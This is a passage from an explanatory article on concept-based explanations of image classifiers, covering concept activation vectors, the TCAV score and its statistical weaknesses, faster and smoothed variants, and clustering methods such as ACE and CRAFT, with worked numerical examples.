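# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers: concepts defined by examples and concepts defined in an ontology

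## What it means to explain an image classifier by concepts

Concept-based explanation methods use familiar words, such as "striped" or "wheel", to describe how a neural network classifies images. An image classifier takes a picture and picks a label for it from a fixed list, which might include "zebra" and "fire engine". Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's labels match those on a large set of example pictures. Nobody writes the rules for choosing a label, and the finished weights mean nothing to a human reader. The field of explainable AI tries to make such systems intelligible, and its work on concepts is fairly recent. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) reviews the literature from 2017 onward and sorts the methods into nine categories.

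Many concept-based methods use a collection of striped pictures to specify what "striped" means. An ontology, which is a set of formal statements about how the classes and relations in a domain depend on one another, gives the word a definition instead. The same image can count as striped under one approach but not the other, partly because of how a classifier works.

### From pixels to a class score

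A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel. It processes the list in stages called layers. Each layer typically computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results on. The activation of a layer is the list of numbers it produces for one image. If the layer has m units, the list has m numbers, which can serve as the image's coordinates in a space of m dimensions. Image networks often arrange a layer as a grid with several numbers at each position. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, an early and influential paper on concepts, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) flatten the grid into a single list. A grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers at each gives a point in 100,352 dimensions.

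The last layer produces one number per class, called the logit or class score. To turn logits into probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The probability of "zebra" therefore depends on the logits of all the classes, not just the zebra logit. The explanation methods relevant here mostly use the logit.

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) splits the network at a chosen layer and writes it as f = g∘h, where h maps an image x to its activation z = h(x) and g maps z to the class scores. One can use h to check whether information about stripes has reached the layer, but needs g to determine whether that information affects the zebra logit.

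An analyst can address the question about h by training a linear classifier on activations. Suppose the analyst runs fifty pictures of striped things and fifty of other things through h, which gives a hundred points. The linear classifier is a rule of the form "striped if w·z + b > 0", where w holds one weight per unit of the layer and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to classify as many points as possible correctly. The boundary is a flat surface in the activation space, and w is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side. Kim and colleagues call this direction a concept activation vector, or CAV. The network's own weights don't change. When Kim and colleagues trained such classifiers at successive layers, the classifiers separated colours well throughout the network, while accuracy on objects and people rose towards the later layers.

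High accuracy does not show that the network uses the concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) points out that the analyst trains this classifier separately from the network, so it may pick up a correlation between activation and concept that the network never uses. For example, the classifier could detect stripes from a layer's activations even if stripes had no effect on the zebra logit.

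### Where and what

A common way to explain a single classification is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image in which bright areas mark the pixels that most affect the result. The simplest kind uses the derivative of a class's logit with respect to each pixel, which is how fast the logit would change if that pixel changed slightly. On a photograph of a zebra, the map might highlight the animal's flank. But the flank has stripes, strong contrast, short hair and part of the outline of a horse, and the map could look much the same whichever of these the network relied on, so the viewer has to guess which property mattered.

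Some properties of an image have no particular location for a saliency map to highlight. The user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that participants who saw saliency maps mentioned legs, tails and bellies more often than those who did not, and colour and background less often. The study's explanation is that a general attribute like colour cannot be assigned to individual pixels, so maps usually leave it out, and people may then give it too little weight.

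*Visual-TCAV* (2024), which combines heat maps with concepts, was applied to an image of an ox that a network had labelled "dalmatian". It attributed more than half of the dalmatian logit to the concept "spotted". That figure is the method's own estimate, but it suggests a cause of the error that one could investigate. A heat map that only highlighted the ox's hide would not have shown which property of the hide mattered.

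Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from saliency maps what a network relies on. They built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and trained four networks on versions that differed in how often the caption was wrong. Testing the networks on pictures without captions gave a rough ground truth, since a network that had relied on captions would do badly. Fifty online workers then studied saliency maps from two of the networks and rated how important the image and the caption had each been. The workers identified the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The researchers checked concept scores against the ground truth themselves and didn't show them to the workers, so the experiment counts against saliency maps more than it shows that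 people understand concepts better.

The wider evidence is less negative. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found that saliency maps sometimes improve people's performance, but they also commonly have no effect or even make it worse. The choice of mapping method made surprisingly little difference. This fits the view that the problem is the limit on what any heat map can express, which a sharper map would not fix, although the review did not set out to test this.

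Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes, and an informative explanation can lack it. *xAI-CV* (2025), an overview of explanation methods for images, lists among the limits of saliency maps that many methods produce similar heat maps even after someone randomises the network's weights. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) notes that a map can be well localised, falling neatly on the labelled object, without being faithful, and that a faithful map can be badly localised. For example, if a zebra classifier relies on savanna grass, a faithful map highlights the grass and scores poorly against a box drawn around the animal. Concept-based explanations can also be unfaithful. "Striped" is a satisfying explanation of "zebra", but a particular network may not rely on stripes.

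### Three meanings of "concept"

Researchers disagree about what a concept such as "striped" is when it appears in an explanation. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov et al., 2024) collects several definitions of a concept, including a high-level feature that matters to the model's decision, a notion that can be expressed in natural language, a meaningful region of an image, and a logical predicate. For a zebra's stripes, it is enough to distinguish between the concept as a set of pictures, as a word and as a predicate.

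Kim and colleagues define a concept with a set of pictures. For "striped", they collect photographs of striped objects and contrast them with random photographs, so nobody has to write down what "striped" means. The concept is whatever the striped pictures have in common, as far as the chosen layer represents it, and a new picture counts as striped to the extent that its activation resembles theirs. This makes it easy to test any idea that can be illustrated, including ideas that played no part in training. In one experiment by Kim and colleagues, thirty search-engine pictures per concept were enough.

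A word has a dictionary sense. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues take the natural-language notion as their default and give the synonym sets of WordNet, a lexical database, as an example. Biologists have a stricter dictionary in the OBO Foundry's *Phenotype And Trait Ontology*, a catalogue of the qualities an organism can have. In its entries, as displayed by the zebrafish database ZFIN, *banded*, with "striped" as a synonym, is a colour pattern in which transverse stripes of one hue or saturation cross another. *Striated* is a quality of shape, for things marked by narrow lines or grooves. By these definitions, a ridged white shell is striated but not striped. The shadows between its ridges may look exactly like stripes in a photograph, and someone collecting pictures of striped things from a search engine could easily include a few such shells.

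These entries are written for human readers, whereas a logical predicate is something a program can reason with. As a predicate, "striped" is a symbol that is true or false of each thing, and its meaning lies in the formal statements that connect it to other symbols, such as "whatever is striped has a colour pattern" and "every zebra has some striped part". Ontologies are made of such statements, usually written in formal languages called description logics. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues stress that relations of this kind constrain what a classifier may consistently report. For example, a head is part of a person, so a detected head should imply a person. Separate sets of pictures impose no such constraint, so a "zebra" classifier and a "striped" classifier trained on them can contradict each other on any image. The survey concluded in 2024 that concept-based explanation had related its concepts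 to one another only vaguely and had left predicates underexplored.

Harnad's 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem* defines "zebra" as "horse" & "stripes". Somebody who had never seen a zebra could recognise one from this definition, provided that they had already tied "horse" and "stripes" to perception by learning from instances. Harnad calls this tie grounding. Without it, he argues, a system of definitions is like a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese for a reader who knows no Chinese, because each entry leads only to further entries. The entry for "banded" has the same problem, since it explains being striped in terms of "stripes". A definition can also be wrong in ways that a good set of zebra pictures is not. Harnad's is too loose, because a horse in a striped blanket would satisfy it.

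### Finished networks, supplied names

Explanation methods also differ in when they introduce concepts. Post-hoc methods look for concepts in the activations of a trained network. Other methods build concepts into the network from the start. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from those alone. Concepts that are built in play a role in the prediction by design, whereas with a post-hoc method this has to be demonstrated. But building them in requires labels. According to Poeta and colleagues, it can take up to one annotation per concept per image, so a hundred concepts on ten thousand images can mean a million annotations.

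Either a user or an algorithm can choose the concepts. A user can name a concept, supply labelled examples of it, and test whether the network encodes it, but may leave out something the network depends on. An algorithm can instead search the activations for recurring clusters or directions without being told what to look for. It may find concepts that the model relies on but that, as *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) cautions, people cannot necessarily interpret. Someone still has to name these concepts, typically by looking at the images that best represent them, so their meaning also depends on examples.

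The framework of Kůr and colleagues covers all these methods. It defines a concept as any function that assigns each possible image a number between 0 and 1 for the degree to which the concept is present. This is a useful common language, but it describes a concept only by the images it applies to. If every zebra image is also a striped one, the value of "striped" will never fall below the value of "zebra", but the definition of a concept does not require this.

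### Examples and definitions

Logicians distinguish a concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, from its intension, the set of attributes those things share. Poeta and colleagues make this precise for a given collection of objects and attributes, with a record of which object has which attribute. A set of these objects and a set of these attributes form a concept when the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the attributes.

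The choice of examples can change which concept they define. In a toy case with three animals (zebra, tiger, horse) and two attributes (striped, hoofed), the striped animals are the zebra and the tiger. Being striped is the only attribute they share, so the set of animals and the set of attributes match and form a concept. If someone illustrates "striped" with zebras alone, the examples define "striped and hoofed" instead, even if they are labeled "striped", because the zebra has both attributes and no other animal does.

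In practice, a set of examples contains only a small fraction of the images that show a concept, and nobody has a complete list of the attributes that a layer registers, so explanations based on examples can vary. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a study of how trustworthy concept-based explanations are, notes that the choice of examples, layer or probing dataset may lead to different explanations for the same model. A definition of "striped" stays the same whichever photographs are used, and a program can draw conclusions from it. But it cannot be applied to an image until someone has linked its terms to image content, and a network may have learned nothing that corresponds to those terms.

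## Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

Kim and colleagues proposed a method that uses example images of a concept to measure how often the concept supports a class. The first step finds a concept activation vector (CAV), which alone can show only that a layer contains information about the concept. The second step, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), checks whether a small move along the CAV would raise the class score.

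### From example images to a vector

To test "striped", an analyst needs a probe set, which consists of a positive set of striped pictures and a negative set, usually of random photographs. The chosen layer again splits the network into h and g, and gₖ stands for the part of g that computes the logit of class k. A linear classifier trained on the activations h(x) supplies the weights w, and the CAV is w scaled to length 1:

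v = w / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The classifier's constant b only determines where the boundary lies, and the later steps do not use it.

Many boundaries can usually separate the two groups of images, because activation spaces have far more dimensions than a probe set has images. A flat surface can almost always split a hundred points in 100,352 dimensions perfectly, whatever their labels. Perfect accuracy on the training images is therefore no evidence that the layer represents stripes, and Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images. The choice of classifier also matters, since different kinds produce different boundaries. As Wenkmann and Garreau note in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original code uses a linear support vector machine by default. It is designed to leave the widest possible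 gap between the two groups.

Kim and colleagues checked their vectors by eye. They generated pictures that maximized a network's activation along a CAV, and the patterns for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" looked like the intended concepts. They also ranked images by the cosine similarity between their activations and a CAV, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. When they ranked pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. Such ranking is a quick way to find out what the classifier has learned from a set of examples.

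### From the vector to a score

Suppose that the activation of a zebra photograph moves a tiny distance ε along the CAV. The directional derivative is the resulting change in the zebra logit, divided by ε, as ε shrinks to zero:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [gₖ(h(x) + εv) − gₖ(h(x))] / ε = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v

The gradient, ∇gₖ, lists how fast the logit rises as the activation of each unit in the layer increases. Multiplying the gradient and the CAV entry by entry and adding up the products gives S(x), which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity. A simple saliency map also consists of derivatives of the logit, but it has one for each pixel instead of a single number for the whole image.

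The TCAV score combines these numbers over Xₖ, a set of images that belong to class k:

TCAV score = (number of images in Xₖ with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in Xₖ)

Suppose a layer has two units, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and five zebra images have the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0.5), (−1, 1) and (0.5, −1). For the third image, the dot product of the gradient and the CAV is −1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2. The five sensitivities are 0.6, 0.8, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.5. Three of them are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5.

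The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities. If the last sensitivity were −50 instead of −0.5, the average would drop from 0.18 to −9.72, but the score would still be 3/5. A concept that raises every zebra's logit by a negligible amount gets a perfect score of 1. Scores of 0.9 for "striped" and 0.6 for "hoofed" therefore don't show that stripes matter one and a half times as much as hooves. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take magnitude into account, but they chose the share of positive signs because it is easy to interpret.

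Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A score near 0 normally means that the concept lowers the class score for almost every image. But Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a concept the network ignores completely also gets a score of 0, because sensitivities of exactly zero don't count as positive. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it can come from a direction with no consistent effect or from a concept that clearly raises the class score for half the zebra images and clearly lowers it for the rest.

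The last layer before the logits is a common choice for computing TCAV scores. In many image networks, it feeds straight into a weighted sum, so gₖ(z) = wₖ·z + bₖ. The gradient is then wₖ and S(x) equals wₖ·v for every image. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the score must then be 0 or 1, and uses this to save time, since one multiplication replaces a pass through the network for each image. If an analyst computes many CAVs at such a layer and their scores average 0.8, then 80% of the CAVs had a positive product with wₖ. The average does not measure the share of zebra images with positive sensitivity to stripes.

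### Testing against chance

A linear classifier will find a boundary between any two sets of pictures, including two random ones, so a meaningless "concept" also gets a CAV and a score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different batch of random images each time. A real concept should produce similar scores across runs. They then apply a two-sided t-test with a null value of 0.5, the score one would expect on average from directions that have nothing to do with the class. If n runs give an average score M with standard deviation s, the test statistic is

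t = (M − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Kim and colleagues halve the usual p-value threshold to correct for testing two hypotheses, and drop concepts that fail the test. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed.

With 500 runs, the test can detect small differences from 0.5. An average TCAV score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives t ≈ 4.5, which is highly significant, although the concept raises the class score for barely more than half of the images. Significance means that the TCAV score reliably differs from 0.5, but the analyst still has to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

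The procedure also replaces only the random images, keeping the same positive set in every run. If most of the striped pictures happen to show animals on grass, all 500 vectors will share that flaw and the test will not reveal it. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on finding the shortcuts that networks use, reports that small changes to a concept's example images can shift its score substantially.

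### Relative vectors

Related concepts often have CAVs that point in similar directions. Kim and colleagues give brown hair and black hair as an example. Both sets of pictures differ from random photographs in much the same way, because they show hair. To compare two such concepts C and D, an analyst can train a linear classifier with C's example set P_C as the positive set and D's example set P_D as the negative set. The classifier's scaled weight vector is the relative CAV v_{C,D}. The product h(x)·v_{C,D} then indicates whether an image lies further towards C or towards D. The negative set can also combine examples of several concepts. Kim and colleagues describe a relative CAV for "striped" that uses dotted and meshed textures as the negative set.

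*Concept Boundary Vectors*, a 2024 paper on an alternative construction, defines every CAV as a relative one, a vector that points from the activations of one concept to those of another. The ordinary CAV is then the special case in which the second "concept" is a random photograph. This view seems right, because the meaning of a CAV always depends on both sets. A vector that separates stripes from dots leaves out whatever the two share, such as being a regular pattern with strong contrast. It can show that stripes raise a zebra logit more than dots do, but it might show no difference in a network that responds to any regular pattern. Swapping the two sets reverses the vector and the sign of every sensitivity, so a relative score of 0.9 for "striped" implies 0.1 for "dotted", leaving aside sensitivities of exactly zero. The low score doesn't mean that dots would count against "zebra" in a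 comparison with random images.

### The original experiments

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Many results matched common sense, such as the importance of "red" for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Others suggested biases in the training data, such as the high relevance of "female" to the class "apron". "Red", "striped" and "female" were not among the networks' class labels.

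Kim and colleagues tested the class "dumbbell" with only thirty pictures per concept and found that "arms" was more important to the class than the other concepts they tried. Researchers had already suspected this, because a picture of a dumbbell generated by a network included an arm holding it. TCAV quantified the suspected link, but agreement with an earlier finding is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would have been.

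The caption experiment came closer to a real test, because each network's accuracy on pictures without captions provided an approximate ground truth. At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of carrying a random word such as "rabbit" instead of the correct caption. Kim and colleagues trained one set of CAVs on images of each class and another on captions whose surrounding pixels they had shuffled. For cabs, the image concept scored higher than the caption concept in all four networks, which agreed with the accuracy figures. For cucumbers, the image concept's score and the accuracy without captions both rose with the noise level. The experiment covered four networks and a coarse choice between picture and text, so it shows that TCAV can detect a large difference in what a network uses, but not whether it can tell stripes from other features of a zebra.

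The accompanying study of saliency maps compared two mapping methods, and people did barely better than chance with them. Whenever one method conveyed the right answer, the other did not, and a user who relied on only one could not have known whether it was right.

In the medical case, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 (no disease) to 4. At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use for that level and a low score to an irrelevant one. At level 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that indicates a more severe level. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, so the score plausibly explained a known error. The doctor the researchers consulted wanted to reduce the influence of that sign, but the researchers did not retrain the network to test whether this would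 fix the error.

### A stricter test on skin images

In November 2026, Rahman, Islam and colleagues published much stronger evidence on accuracy in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained 16 classifiers, each with one known target, a structure that dermatologists look for in magnified images of the skin. They paired training images that differed strongly in the target structure but hardly at all in six others, so that a classifier could not easily succeed by using one of those instead. TCAV passed if it ranked the target highest, and significantly above random vectors, in at least six of eight settings. It passed for 11 of the 16 classifiers. The five failures included all four classifiers that used a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

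A rival method identified all 16 targets. It generated images with more or less of one structure and measured how the classifier's logit changed. The comparison somewhat favours this method, since the same network supplied both the labels that defined the targets and those that controlled the image generator. But it also passed all 12 tests that the researchers could run with labels from a second network.

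TCAV was also inconsistent. Two classifiers with the same design and training data, but different random starting weights, should rely on broadly similar concepts. The average rank correlation between their concept profiles was 0.88 with the image-generating method but 0.32 with TCAV. Rahman and colleagues also tried a classifier trained on shuffled melanoma labels, which had nothing real to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% of the typical value for melanoma classifiers trained on the real labels. Its logits hardly varied from one image to another, but TCAV does not measure this because it counts only signs.

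The results also depended on the software. With the default settings of Captum, a popular library of explanation methods, 95.8% of the TCAV scores were exactly 0 or 1. A network that is linear after the chosen layer would produce such scores, although there may be other causes. Captum's version identified none of the three targets the researchers tried it on.

### Simpler ways to compute the vector

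Several newer methods do without a trained classifier. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, average the activations of all the images in the probe set and then take the direction from this overall mean to the mean of the positive images:

v ∝ mean of h(x) over positive images − mean of h(x) over all images

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the last step again scales the vector to length 1. A related method subtracts the mean of the negative images instead of the overall mean. Both formulas give the same direction because the overall mean lies on the line between the two group means.

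FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than a support vector machine, and up to 63.6 times faster. For the network ResNet50, computing one vector took about one second instead of 135, a considerable saving for someone who needs hundreds of vectors per concept. In most of the networks, FastCAV also separated held-out concept images from random ones slightly better. The vectors from the two methods had cosine similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the directions are the same under strong assumptions: both groups follow bell-shaped distributions with the same spread in every direction, and the space has so many dimensions that nearly every image helps determine the support vector machine's boundary. They recommend at least 60 example images per concept, twice as many as in the dumbbell test.

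FastCAV vectors also change less when the analyst draws new random images. In Inception V3, repeated FastCAV vectors for the same concept averaged a cosine similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.34 for the support vector machine. This is partly because the standard code trains the support vector machine with a procedure that is itself random. Wenkmann and Garreau likewise found that the difference of means gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time, and Aslam and colleagues found that it gave more stable TCAV scores.

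A more basic argument against using a classifier's weights, made by Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) in *Navigating Neural Space*, is that the weights that best separate the groups can point away from the change that the concept causes. Suppose that unit 1 of a layer responds to stripes plus background brightness, while unit 2 responds to brightness alone. Adding stripes to a picture changes only unit 1, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). But a classifier detects stripes best by subtracting unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels out the brightness, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1). If a class logit depends only on brightness and falls as unit 2 rises, its gradient is (0, −1). The product of this gradient with (1, −1) is positive, so TCAV would count stripes as supporting the class, although adding stripes would not change the logit. With (1, 0) the product is zero. The difference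 of means is close to (1, 0) as long as average brightness is the same in the positive and negative images.

Pahde and colleagues tested this on artificial images of birds in which exactly one body part identified each of ten species. Since a network had to use that part, the TCAV score for that part should have been far from 0.5. With the difference of means, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested. With classifier weights, they were closer to 0.5 in two of the three. However, the classifiers were better at deciding whether an image contained a concept, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for that. For TCAV, the vector has to describe what changes when the concept appears, as the difference of means does.

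Averaging does not help if the positive and negative images differ in something besides the concept. When Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the class "ladybug", "polka-dotted" was important, as expected, but in later layers so was "striped". They suspect this was because many ladybug photographs include blades of grass.

### Why the score varies

Even with a good method for computing vectors, the TCAV score can change from one run to the next. Wenkmann and Garreau describe an analyst who gets 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and would draw different conclusions from each. They proved that the variance of a CAV, summed over its entries, falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of the sensitivity S(x) for a given image falls at the same rate. But in most of their experiments, which covered images, text and tabular data, the variance of the TCAV score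 levelled off as N grew.

They attribute this to borderline images, whose sensitivity is close to zero. However precisely one estimates the vector, a tiny remaining error can flip the sign for such an image and change its vote from 0 to 1. Schnoor and colleagues work this out for a single image, assuming that its estimated sensitivity follows a normal distribution with mean μ, the true value, and variance σ²/N. The probability of a positive vote is then

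Φ(√N · μ / σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If μ is above zero, this approaches 1 as N grows, and the vote settles down. If μ is exactly zero, it stays at one half for every N. The vote remains a coin flip no matter how many images the analyst collects.

Their alternative, α-TCAV, replaces each vote with a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how clear the evidence is. For m images it is

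(1/m) · Σ Φ(κ · S(xᵢ) / τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity of image i, which reflects the uncertainty in the CAV, and κ controls how sharply the votes switch from 0 to 1. As κ approaches infinity, the formula approaches the ordinary TCAV score. With κ = 1, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and a flat prior.

In the example of the five zebra images, suppose that another batch of random images tilts the CAV by about 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), and that τ is 0.4 for every image.

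| Gradient | S with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | TCAV vote | α-TCAV vote | S with CAV (0.8, 0.6) | TCAV vote | α-TCAV vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.93 |
| (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.11 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.69 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Score | | 0.60 | 0.60 | | 0.40 | 0.53 |

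The ordinary score crosses 0.5 because a single image changed sign, while the smoothed score only falls from 0.60 to 0.53.

Researchers disagree about how best to use a fixed number of images. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the original practice of dividing them among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average falls in proportion to the number of runs. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches give noisier vectors, which pull the expected score towards 0.5. Their formulas suggest that splitting helps with neutral concepts but hurts with concepts that have a real effect. For an image with no true sensitivity, splitting 400 images into five runs of 80 cuts the variance of the vote from 0.25 to 0.05. But if the true sensitivity is a tenth of σ, a single vector from all 400 images gives a positive vote with probability 0.98, whereas the average over five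 runs has an expected value of only 0.81 and a slightly higher variance. The analyst doesn't know in advance which kind a concept is. Schnoor and colleagues avoid the choice by computing one vector from all the images and smoothing the votes. They prove that, under their model and for a suitable κ, this gives the same expected score as averaging over runs, with a variance that is never larger.

They tested α-TCAV on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten classes and 250 repetitions of each setting. It reduced the variance as predicted but hardly changed the ranking of the concepts. The variance of the ordinary score also fell as the number of images grew, so the randomness is a problem for individual borderline images more than for whole classes. The choice of examples caused a larger discrepancy. Some attributes are more common in certain species, and a vector from all the available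 pictures often gave noticeably different results from one that weighted the species equally. Adding more images does not correct a probe set that confounds an attribute with a species.

### Vectors for models that read and write

TCAV was designed for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Large multimodal models take text and images as input and generate text, so they have no logit for a class such as zebra. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts TCAV to these models without using hand-picked example images.

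A second model similar to CLIP, which maps pictures and words into a common space, supplies the labels. The cosine similarity between an image and a word such as "tattoo" serves as a measure of how strongly the image shows that concept. The method then fits a regression that predicts these similarities from the activations of the multimodal model. If A is the table of activations, with one row per image, and y is the list of similarities, the regression picks the w that minimises

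‖Aw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets a penalty for large weights. Scaling w to length 1 gives the CAV. In place of a logit, Janizek and colleagues use the log-probability that the model completes a prompt with a given word, such as "malignant". They average the directional derivatives over all images, so that magnitudes count as well as signs, and repeat the procedure on resampled images to test whether the average differs from zero. Because nobody has to collect examples, they could test the 20,000 most common English words along with a list of medical terms.

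The first test used models trained on simple shapes, for which one feature could be changed and its real effect on the output measured. Across 800 settings, the scores had a 0.53 correlation with the measured effects. The method worked for six of eight pairs of features, including red and green, but failed for left and right and for top and bottom. In a further experiment, a feature counted against the correct answer during training but accompanied it in the images used for the analysis. The method identified the direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between concept labels and outputs. This is strong evidence that using the gradients helps.

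On photographs of skin lesions, the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura", a purple rash. But the images furthest along these vectors showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy. When Janizek and colleagues drew ink dots on pictures of plain skin, the probability of "malignant" rose in the cases that the scores had predicted. The classifier was therefore using ink as a shortcut, but the method had labelled it with the wrong concepts. They describe the method as a tool for generating hypotheses, which a person has to interpret and check.

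### Treating a concept as a direction

All these methods assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Research on superposition, which Schmalwasser and colleagues cite, gives this assumption some support. In superposition, a network encodes more features than a layer has units by giving them almost perpendicular directions. A space with m dimensions has room for only m exactly perpendicular directions, so the features overlap slightly. This is one reason why a vector labelled with one concept may also respond to another.

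This assumption implies several others. Adding stripes to a horse must shift its activation in about the same direction as adding stripes to a shirt. TCAV relies on this because it learns the vector from pictures of striped things in general and then applies it to zebras. Moving along the vector must also strengthen the concept, and moving the other way must weaken it, without changing other concepts. Some methods for repairing networks depend heavily on other concepts staying unchanged. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes one that suppresses an unwanted feature by removing the part of each activation that lies along the feature's CAV, v. In the simplest case, this replaces the activation z with z − (z·v)v. If v also carries information about a useful feature, the network loses that too.

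A flat boundary can separate striped from unstriped images even if stripes shift the activations of horses one way and those of shirts another, so a classifier that separates the two groups does not confirm the assumption. An analyst who can insert the concept into an image can check the assumption directly. Pahde and colleagues pasted time stamps into skin images, took the difference between the activations with and without the stamp as the true direction for each image, and compared it with the CAV. CAVs computed as a difference of means matched these directions better than CAVs taken from classifier weights. This check is much harder for a zebra's stripes, because it requires a convincing picture of the same zebra without them. The assumption may not hold for left and right, which would explain the failure there, although the labels from the second model could also be the cause. If the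 striped images form several separate groups in the activation space, or fill a curved part of it, no single vector can describe them all.

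## Concepts found as clusters, factors and regions of activations

TCAV can test only concepts that somebody thinks of and illustrates with examples. Other methods search the activations of unlabelled images for whatever recurs. They treat a concept as a group of image pieces that the network represents similarly, or as a pattern that appears alongside other patterns in many activations.

### Clusters of image segments

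The most prominent of these methods is Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. ACE explains one class at a time. For "zebra", it takes about fifty zebra pictures and cuts each into segments (patches of adjacent, similar pixels). It cuts each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures. It then enlarges every segment to the size of a full picture, fills any gaps with grey, and records the classifier's activation at one layer.

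The next step, K-means clustering, divides the activations z₁, …, zₙ into K groups. It looks for the grouping and the group centres μ that minimise

Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

where c(i) is the group of segment i. The usual algorithm assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 groups, kept only the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and dropped groups whose segments came from just a few pictures. Each remaining group then served as the positive set for a CAV, and its TCAV score measured its importance to the class.

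Each group is a similarity cluster, a set of image segments whose activations are closer to the average of their own set than to the average of any other. Distance in the activation space is the only criterion, so two segments may be grouped because both are striped or because both show black and white patches with a blurred green edge, and the calculation does not distinguish between these cases.

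Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of the network Inception V3. The most important cluster for "basketball" showed players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 training pictures of the class, and 48 contained a jersey. They also pasted segments from a class's four most important clusters at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, including "zebra", the network labelled more than 80% of these collages correctly, so it evidently doesn't need the outline of an animal to recognise a zebra. The collage test is better evidence of what the network relies on than a TCAV score, because it tests the network's output.

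The clusters also looked coherent to people. Thirty participants, asked to find the one image in six that did not belong, were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. But ACE may split one concept across several clusters. For one class, it returned separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the network represents the three surfaces differently or whether the clusters should be merged into one "ocean" concept.

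### Activations as mixtures of parts

K-means puts each segment into exactly one cluster, so a piece of striped flank in front of grass has to count as either stripes or grass. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that allows for both. It starts with the images that the network labels "zebra", rightly or wrongly, since the aim is to explain the network and not the people who labelled the data. It cuts them into random rectangular crops, which avoids the grey filling, and stacks the crops' activations as the rows of a table A. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and V, that minimise

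½ ‖A − UVᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or V

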